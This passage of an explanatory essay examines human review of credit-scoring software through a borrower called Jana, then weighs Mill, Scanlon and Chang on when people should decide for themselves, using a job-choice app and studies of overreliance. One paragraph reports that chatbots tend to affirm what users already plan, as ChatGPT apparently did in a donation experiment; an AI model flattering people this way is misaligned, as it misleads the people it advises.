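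The pressure is greatest near the boundaries between classes, where five points can turn "good" into "acceptable". When SCHUFA changed its method, about 8% of people fell into a worse class and 9% rose into a better one, according to *Neuer SCHUFA-Score stuft viele Verbraucher deutlich schlechter ein*. This comes close to redefining creditworthiness, because SCHUFA's standard had changed while the stored data about these people had not.

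### Do human reviewers correct the software?

Jana asks for a person to review her loan application. A clerk opens the file and sees a score of 678 and a refusal. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, warned that people in the clerk's position often lack the time, context or skills to do more than "rubber stamp" what the computer has prepared. They may also follow the computer's recommendation to limit their own responsibility. If the clerk approves the loan and Jana defaults, the clerk's manager will ask why, but nobody will ask about a refusal.

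The best-known critique of this remedy is by Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that, according to most of the evidence, people are generally unable to make the corrections the policies expect. He thinks the policies also do harm, since they make flawed software look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes onto the staff who use it. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works in tests. Green wrote about governments, but a bank could run the same tests.

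A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre comes closest to Jana's case. In its experiment, 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which more training in how algorithms work wouldn't change.

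Advice can also change what reviewers care about. In 2021, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen reported an experiment with 2,140 people, none of them professionals, some of whom decided on government loans. Seeing a risk score made these participants more averse to risk, and they gave out 8.3% less aid, which cancelled out the benefit of more accurate predictions. A loan programme is meant to help people as well as recover the money, but the score measures only the risk of not being repaid, and participants gave repayment more weight.

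People don't always follow the software, though. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 that seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's. Judges hear from lawyers on both sides and are used to giving reasons for their decisions. A bank clerk with ten minutes per file is more like the people in the labelling experiment described earlier, who let more mistakes stand when correcting them took extra effort.

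It is also harder to say what counts as a mistake in lending than in labelling. Suppose a bank earns €1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €5,000 on one that she doesn't. It breaks even when

chance of default × €5,000 = (1 − chance of default) × €1,000,

which gives a chance of default of one in six, or about 17%. Now suppose that 20 out of 100 applicants with Jana's score would default. If the bank lent to all of them, it would earn €80,000 from the other 80 and lose €100,000 on these 20, so it refuses everyone. Four out of five of the people it refuses would have repaid, and yet the score is perfectly accurate.

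A clerk who approves some of these applicants because she likes them will lose the bank €200 per loan on average. She improves on the score only if she knows something that separates safer applicants from riskier ones. If payslips let her pick out 50 people of whom only five would default, the bank would make €20,000. Jana's new salary is information of this kind. But a clerk who reads Jana's contract may also find that Jana is still on probation, and turn her down because of a fact that wasn't in the software's data.

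The order in which the clerk sees the score and the other evidence probably matters. She could read the payslips and Jana's letter and write down her own view before seeing the score, much as the radiologist in the Swedish screening study read each scan independently of the AI. A bank could test this by randomly assigning reviews to clerks who see the score first or last, then comparing how often they depart from the score and how many of their customers repay.

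### Control by an official and a say for the applicant

Even an excellent clerk would still be deciding about Jana. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that the central question for human oversight is whether the person affected by a decision has room to understand, question and reshape it. In Ji's view, debates on oversight concentrate instead on whether the judge, doctor or caseworker still exercises good judgement.

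The argument builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions, which change a person, are hard to undo and close off another life the person might have led. Someone who faces such a decision and takes it as their own is "opting". People can also enter a new life by "converting", when pressure gives them new values without their having a real say, or by "drifting", when circumstances and small steps carry them along. Ji's illusion of opting arises when a system leaves people with options, so they seem to be choosing, but weakens their ability to work out what they want and to change course.

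This takes a bigger decision than a car loan. Suppose Jana dreams of opening her own practice and needs €60,000. She stays in a flat she dislikes, keeps a card she doesn't use, and waits for her credit score to rise. After six years she has an excellent score and a senior post at the clinic, and the practice no longer seems realistic. She has drifted away from her plan, though she could give a sensible reason for every step. A clerk who reviewed her one application fairly wouldn't have noticed the drift.

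Ji thinks existing work on recourse, or ways for people to get an unfavourable decision reversed, doesn't solve this problem either. It identifies what an applicant would have to change to get a loan, but takes the loan as the goal and the lender's criteria as given. Ji wants to protect "meta-capacity", the ability to form, test, revise and contest possible futures. People develop it with help from institutions, role models and chances to experiment. Those with little money and few people to advise them have the most to lose. If Jana's parents can lend her €60,000, a refusal is a nuisance, but otherwise she may conclude that her plan is a bad one.

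Ji makes three demands of AI systems and the institutions that use them. They should make clear what a prediction can't settle, such as whether running a practice would suit Jana. They should fit people's circumstances, including how well people can absorb a mistake. And they should help people return to paths that earlier decisions closed off. SCHUFA has taken a small step towards the third. It now lets people remove a payment default after 18 months, instead of three years, if they settle the debt within 100 days.

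The argument is philosophical, and Ji doesn't measure whether anyone's meta-capacity has declined. The opening example is a security guard in Guangdong whom a chatbot led to expect a publishing contract for his poems, which is very different from being refused by a bank. Banks also refused people long before they had software, and Jana might have given up her plan after one conversation with a sceptical bank manager.

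Still, the distinction between control by an official and a say for the applicant helps in judging the new German law. Section 37a puts a human in charge and also lets the applicant give her view and contest the decision. It doesn't let her change the criteria, and no single applicant should be able to, since each would propose the criteria that suited her. But people can change them together through Parliament, whose ban on address data gives everyone who moves house more influence over the score than a private conversation with a clerk would. The government is also funding a study, which runs until the end of 2026, of what a fair and open credit score would require.

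### The case for automated scoring

Credit checks also benefit reliable customers, as the German government argued in its reply to a parliamentary question, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Bundestag, 2026). Suppose half of all applicants have a 2% chance of defaulting and the other half a 10% chance. A lender that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone enough to cover a 6% average default rate. Careful borrowers then pay for the others, and some will decide not to borrow at all. Better scoring doesn't help everybody, however, because the riskier half would pay more.

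A score also remains useful when a customer moves. Nobody at the bank in Leipzig knows Jana or her family, but her years of paid bills in Kassel still count in her favor there. And two people with the same record get the same score, whichever branch they visit and whatever accent they have.

Human lenders have biases too. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), the economist Will Dobbie and colleagues studied a British company that offers expensive short-term loans. Its loan examiners were biased against immigrants and older applicants, judged by the long-run profit from these customers. The bias arose because the company assessed its examiners by a short-term measure, which showed no bias. The researchers estimated that a machine-learning rule aimed at long-run profit could have removed the bias and made the company more money.

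Software can also copy people's biases. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that in the 1980s developed a program to sort applications, modelled on its staff's earlier decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff had done. A credit-scoring model trained on repayment records avoids this problem, because whether a loan is repaid doesn't depend on a clerk's opinion of the borrower. But lenders only observe repayments from people they have lent to. If they have always refused people in Jana's position, they have no record of how many would have repaid.

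A bank could find out whether the score is too harsh on people who move for work by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. With the invented figures above, this would cost €200 per applicant on average, or €100,000 for 500 of them. The bank could also have its clerks review the 500 files before lending, then see whether the applicants they would have approved repaid more often than the rest.

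## Which decisions people have reason to make themselves

Many decisions in a person's own life can't be tested the way a bank can test its credit score, by lending to people it would normally refuse and counting how many repay. Suppose Nadia has job offers in Leeds, where her father lives with Parkinson's disease, and in Edinburgh, three hours away by train. She could ask her friends, a chatbot or a scoring tool for advice, and she could let any of them decide for her.

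Advisers make mistakes, which is a good reason not to follow them blindly, but one that weakens as they improve. It is more revealing to ask what reason Nadia would have to decide for herself if her adviser were never wrong about how each job would turn out or how content she would be in it. Mill, Scanlon and Ruth Chang each suggest an answer.

### Mill on choosing a plan of life

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill objects to living by custom without thinking. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have drawn the wrong lesson from it. A sound custom may still not suit a particular person. Even if it does, someone who follows it only because it is the custom gets no practice "in discerning or in desiring what is best".

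A perfectly accurate adviser would know everything relevant and what suited Nadia, so only the point about practice would still apply. In a similar case, Mill grants that a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without using his own judgement, but asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He also imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the people of his own day with them, though he calls those people "starved specimens" of what human nature could produce.

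Someone who chooses his own plan of life has to observe, foresee, gather material, decide, and then hold to the decision. In Mill's view, people exercise these faculties in proportion to how much of their conduct they determine for themselves. His argument therefore applies to Nadia's choice of career, but hardly at all to her choice of train. Mill also thinks it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, but he leaves each person to work out how other people's experience applies to them. So Nadia can ask her adviser as many questions as she likes, provided she weighs the answers.

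The argument gives people a reason to make plenty of demanding decisions, but not to make any particular one. If Nadia decides difficult things at work every week, she would lose little practice by handing over this decision. In comparing the mental faculties to muscles, Mill assumes, as Eisikovits and Feldman do, that judgement exercised in one area carries over to another. People can also reject his ideal of human worth. He discusses Calvinists, who on his account thought people needed no capacity except the capacity to surrender to God's will.

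### Scanlon on why people want a choice

T. M. Scanlon's work on the value of choice helps explain why a doctor wrongs a patient by acting on a correct prediction of what she would choose instead of asking her. In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988, he asks more generally why people want what happens to depend on their own choices.

Some reasons to decide for oneself are instrumental. When Scanlon orders his own meal, he is more likely to get something he enjoys. But this is true only if he chooses better than others would for him, and in an exotic restaurant his more sophisticated friends might order better. If Nadia had a perfectly accurate adviser, she would have no instrumental reason to decide for herself.

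People also have reasons to decide for themselves that don't depend on accuracy. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to get something she liked if she picked it. The present means something because it reflects his feelings about her, his memory and his attention to what she likes. He first called this value demonstrative and later, in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), representational. He feels even more strongly about choosing for himself what career to follow, where to work and how to live. If Nadia stays in Leeds because her father matters more to her than the salary, her decision expresses that. It would express much less if she was following a software recommendation.

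People can also have reason not to want their choices to express anything. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard forces a mother to choose which of her children will live. Scanlon thinks it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because nobody could then have taken the result as a sign that she loved one child more.

The third value is symbolic. Where people normally choose for themselves, someone who isn't allowed to seems less than competent, which is why teenagers may feel humiliated when their mothers insist on picking their clothes. A perfect adviser wouldn't remove this value, but a change in customs could. If most people let software choose their jobs, nobody would think less of Nadia for doing the same, and she might look eccentric for refusing. Symbolic value also depends mainly on having the choice, so Nadia can take the adviser's suggestion and keep her standing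 as long as everyone accepts that she could have said no.

People disagree about how much a given choice is worth. Some resent even the brief buzzer that reminds them to fasten a seat belt, while Scanlon considers the loss trivial. He says moral argument therefore uses rough, "normalized" values. By these values, choosing what one wears and whom one lives with is very important, and choosing such things for others is much less important. An institution has to use these rough values, but Nadia can consider how much a choice is worth to her.

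### Chang on options that are on a par

Mill and Scanlon would see some value in Nadia's choosing for herself even if the adviser could identify the better job. Ruth Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that sometimes neither option is better, in which case the adviser can offer no further guidance.

In Chang's example, someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, any improvement to the pie would make it the tastier of the two. Adding whipped cream definitely improves the pie, but the taster still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. Chang concludes that the original pie was neither better nor worse than the sorbet, nor equally good, and calls this fourth relation parity. Two options are on a par if they are very different in kind but similar in overall value, and neither is better.

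Chang thinks hard choices between careers, homes and partners are often like this. For someone who wants both financial security and intellectual excitement, the facts don't settle whether law or philosophy is the better career. But she can commit herself to the excitement, and her commitment gives her a reason to choose philosophy that she didn't have before. Or she can drift into law because it is safe or would please her parents. Chang regards both responses as rational, but she thinks people make themselves who they are by committing.

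If the jobs in Leeds and Edinburgh are on a par, a perfectly accurate adviser could tell Nadia so, and might even predict which one she would commit to. But on Chang's account, the new reason to prefer one job comes entirely from Nadia's own will, so until she commits herself, the prediction gives her no reason to prefer either.

All this depends on whether parity exists. A more common view is that hard choices are hard because people don't know enough. On that view, one of the jobs is better for Nadia, and a perfect adviser could tell her which. Chang replies that the person with the two desserts isn't missing any information, since she is the authority on what tastes better to her. This is convincing for desserts, but people choosing careers do lack a lot of information, and Chang has to extrapolate from the simpler case to theirs. Other philosophers, including John Broome, suspect that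 "better" is too vague to settle such cases. Chang objects that it would then be all right to settle them arbitrarily, and that nobody should choose a career by tossing a coin. This won't persuade readers who see nothing wrong with tossing a coin once the reasons run out.

Parity also occurs in small decisions, such as Chang's examples of haircuts and toaster ovens, so her theory doesn't pick out the decisions that matter most. This is a problem when she applies it to machines. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), she thinks a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person to decide. The paper objects that picking arbitrarily is fine in some hard choices, and that waiting for a person often defeats the purpose of automating. For example, software that books meeting rooms shouldn't stop whenever one room has a better view and another has better chairs.

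### The case for handing decisions over

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did about as well as the experts, or better, in all but one of the 16 to 20 studies it covered. By 1996 there were 136 such studies, on a wide range of predictions. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* found that the rules were almost always at least as good as the experts. A later analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the rules' average advantage at about 10%. The rules were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and about as accurate as the experts in most of the others. People seem to be good at collecting information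 but less good at combining it.

An expert who insists on using her own judgement may therefore be making other people bear the consequences of her mistakes. The same evidence applies to parts of Nadia's decision. She may expect to visit her father every other weekend if she moves to Edinburgh. A rule based on how often other people visited ailing parents who lived far away would probably predict her visits more accurately than her intentions do. But Meehl and his successors could tell which predictions were better only because they had outcomes to compare them with, and Nadia has no outcome against which to check how much weekends with her father ought to count.

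People can also govern their own lives by handing over decisions. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that civilisation advances as people become able to do more important things without thinking about them. The essay distinguishes four kinds of technology: those that extend a person's abilities, arrange her options, imitate her judgement or replace it. Even when technology replaces someone's judgement, people can remain in charge at another level. Autopilots make the corrections that pilots used to make, but pilots still know how to fly, and people still set the rules. Similarly, Nadia might tell her bank to move a tenth of her salary into savings every month, so that she decides once instead of every payday.

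The essay still finds replacement the most troubling of the four, because people who no longer make judgements lose the practice that autonomy requires. It also warns about software that gives people plausible answers before they have thought about the problem, because people who only choose among answers get less practice in deliberating. This is Mill's point again, and it has the same limit, since Nadia has to deliberate about some things but not about her savings every month.

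Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, questions whether anybody makes decisions independently. He cites experiments at Lund University in which people chose the face they found most attractive, and researchers then handed them a different one. Most didn't notice the switch and went on to explain why they had chosen the new face. People may know less about their own reasons than they suppose. But hardly anyone cares which stranger's face they picked, and Nadia would notice if she had chosen Leeds and somebody sent her to Edinburgh. Cavalli still wants to protect autonomy. He thinks people can do this better by looking after the surroundings in which they choose than by trying to be free of outside influence.

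Decisions also take time and energy, and some people have much less of both to spare. A well-paid manager hires an accountant and a financial adviser, while a single mother with two jobs compares insurers, fills in benefit forms and picks a school herself late at night. It would be unkind to tell her that she ought to do all this herself to preserve her abilities, when software could give her some of the help that richer people buy. Scanlon's account supports her using it, since the value of a choice depends on the conditions in which a person has to make it. But the help may be unequal too, because a paid adviser can ask a client about her family, while a free app may only have the fields its designers thought of.

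### Two job offers and a missing field

Nadia tries such an app. It prompts her to rate each job from 0 to 10 on three criteria and to divide 100% among the criteria by how much each matters to her.

| Criterion | Weight | Edinburgh | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 40% | 9 | 6 |
| Career prospects | 30% | 8 | 6 |
| Interest of the work | 30% | 7 | 8 |
| Weighted score | | 8.1 | 6.6 |

Edinburgh scores highest by a wide margin. The arithmetic is correct, and Nadia stands by every number she entered. But she has left out her father, and nothing on the screen shows that he is missing.

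When she remembers, she adds a fourth criterion for living near him, and gives Edinburgh 2 and Leeds 10. Now she has to choose its weight, *w*. The app shrinks the other weights in proportion to make room, so the scores become

Edinburgh = 8.1 × (1 − *w*) + 2 × *w*

Leeds = 6.6 × (1 − *w*) + 10 × *w*.

| Weight of living near her father | Edinburgh | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 6.9 |
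| 20% | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 7.6 |

The two jobs tie when *w* is 1.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 16%. If Nadia is certain that her father counts for much more than a sixth of the decision, the app has helped her choose between them.

If she isn't certain of the weight, she can't look it up. The app could suggest equal weights for all four criteria, and Leeds would win by 7.5 to 6.5, but the result would be different if its designer had split "pay" into salary and pension. The app could instead infer the weight from her behaviour. If it found from her calendar that she had visited her father once a month, it might propose 12%. Edinburgh would then win, but that weight would reflect how she lived when he was less ill. The ratings are uncertain too. If she could work from Leeds on Fridays, she might give Edinburgh a 5 for closeness instead of a 2, and the jobs would tie at a weight of 23%.

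Suppose Nadia picks the weight at which the jobs tie, and the Edinburgh firm then offers her another £1,000 a year. If she raises its rating for pay even slightly, the Edinburgh job scores higher, because one total can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. But she may still feel just as torn as before. In that case the jobs are on a par in Chang's sense, which no weighted total can represent.

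She might also catch herself raising the weight until Leeds comes out ahead. This biases the comparison, but she may learn more from noticing it than from anything else that evening, because it suggests that she wants to stay. She still has to ask herself whether she wants to be near her father or only dreads feeling guilty.

### Five questions to ask before delegating

The arguments and the example suggest some practical tests.

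1. Is the aim settled? If Nadia wants the cheapest electricity for her usual consumption, it is clear what would count as success, and a comparison website will do better than she will. Choosing between the jobs includes deciding what to aim for, and more accurate predictions leave that part undone.
2. Does the choice express who she is? A letter to her father does, and so does a decision to live near him. Her tax return doesn't.
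3. Can she reverse it? If she dislikes what software chose, she can drop a playlist tomorrow or a supplier next year, but she can't get back two years with her father. An irreversible decision needs more thought, though not always her own. For the dose of a dangerous drug, where the aim is settled, she should want the most accurate method there is.
4. Does the ability need practice? It does if she will need it elsewhere or when the tool fails, and if nothing else in her life exercises it.
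5. Does refusing the tool carry a penalty? If a nurse has to write a report every time she departs from the software's advice, her following it doesn't show that she agrees, or that she has chosen to delegate. A right to a human decision is worth little to an applicant if the person reviewing her case is in the nurse's position.

The table applies these tests to four decisions.

| Decision | Aim settled? | Expresses who one is? | Reversible? | Needs practice? | Penalty for refusing? |
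|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an electricity tariff | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Leeds or Edinburgh | No | Yes | At a high cost | Yes | No |
| Spotting growths in a colonoscopy | Yes | No | Not if the doctor misses one | Yes | Perhaps, if courts come to expect AI |
| Writing a first school essay | Yes, to learn | A little | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if classmates use chatbots |

The tests can conflict. In a colonoscopy, the settled aim and the danger to the patient favour using the software, while the need for practice favours switching it off. Doctors can partly avoid this conflict by practising on recordings, but a pupil writing an essay has no similar option, because practice is the essay's whole purpose. Giving each test a weight and adding up the results would be a mistake, for the reasons Nadia discovered.

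### Do the remedies work?

Many decisions pass some tests and fail others, so people will often want to use a tool without relying on it too much. One way to avoid overreliance is to form a view before seeing the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to build them.

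The experiment is older than today's chatbots, which tend to affirm what people already plan to do, as ChatGPT did in the donation experiment. If Nadia forms a view and then tells the chatbot, she will probably hear that it is a good one. She would do better to write down her view without sharing it, then ask the chatbot for the best case for each job. Forming a view first can also lead to worse decisions where statistical rules are more accurate than people, because someone attached to her own answer may overrule a better one.

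Another remedy is to give advice as questions or hints. The best evidence comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), which reports a mathematics experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some students practised with a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with an AI tutor that gave hints and held back the answer, and some without AI. Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary program than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. On a later exam taken without help, students who had used the ordinary program did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI.

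The hints seem to have prevented the harm, though they didn't leave students better at mathematics than ordinary practice did. The tutor's instructions also contained the correct solutions, which the ordinary program lacked, so the hints may not explain the whole difference. A mathematics problem also has an answer that the tutor can lead students towards. A chatbot that asked Nadia "Who else would this affect?" might have reminded her of her father at once, but one that asked only about salary and promotion would have narrowed her thinking as the app did.

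Evidence on regular unaided practice is mixed. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they worked some days without AI, while Go professionals, who play every match unaided, got better. One possible reason is that players learn immediately whether they have won, whereas the doctors mostly couldn't find out what they had missed. The studies didn't compare people who practised unaided on a fixed schedule with people who always used the tool, so nobody can say how much practice is enough.

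None of the three remedies removes a penalty for disagreeing with the software. If a nurse forms her own view first but then has to write a report to act on it, she will soon stop bothering. Remedies that take time are also hardest on people with little time to spare.

### Protecting fundamental skills

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* proposes protecting only the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy. These are the general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills that democratic decision-making requires, and capacities that AI can't simulate, such as moral thinking and decisions based on values. On this view, it is acceptable to use a robot vacuum cleaner or pocket calculator, but not to ask a language model whom to date or have it write one's first academic essay.

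This is a better target than skill in general, and it explains why it is acceptable for Nadia to forget long division but not how to weigh her father against her career. The last group is the least secure, because a list of things AI can't simulate may need revising with every new model, and people can lose practice by relying on a poor imitation as easily as on a good one. A better reason to protect moral thinking is that people need to do it themselves, whether or not a machine could.

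The proposal's four arguments don't all support the same list. One is based on an imagined electromagnetic pulse that knocks out electronic devices. People would then need arithmetic, map-reading and farming at least as much as moral thinking, and the calculators that the proposal allows would be useless. It would also be enough for some people to have each skill. The argument from a right to an open future fits children best, because they need to keep possibilities open until they are old enough to choose among them. It gives schools a good reason to insist that pupils write without help, but it has little bearing on a 38-year-old. The other two arguments, from unhealthy dependence and from the value of autonomy, apply to adults.

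Somebody would have to draw up the list, and people might put what they are good at first. Philosophers might choose weighing arguments, while nurses might choose noticing that someone is frightened. Official lists also tend to favour skills that an examiner can test, so a programme to protect judgement could end up protecting whatever resembles judgement in an exam. Yao's five capacities avoid part of this problem, because a society can spread them among different people instead of requiring everyone to have all of them.

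Different bodies could reasonably decide what different groups must be able to do unaided. Schools already decide this for children, and professional societies can do the same for doctors, whose patients bear the risk. Such rules are harder to justify for adults' private decisions. Scanlon thinks paternalistic laws are easiest to justify when people risk a very serious loss, tend to choose badly in the circumstances, lose little by not choosing for themselves, and are nearly all prone to the same mistake, so that the law brands no group as inferior. A ban on asking chatbots whom to date would fail most of these tests. People disagree about whether such advice is harmful, and some want it because they are shy or have nobody else to ask. The state could still teach people the skills to make these decisions themselves, and ensure that those who decide without the software don't lose a job, a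 loan or a place in the queue for doing so.
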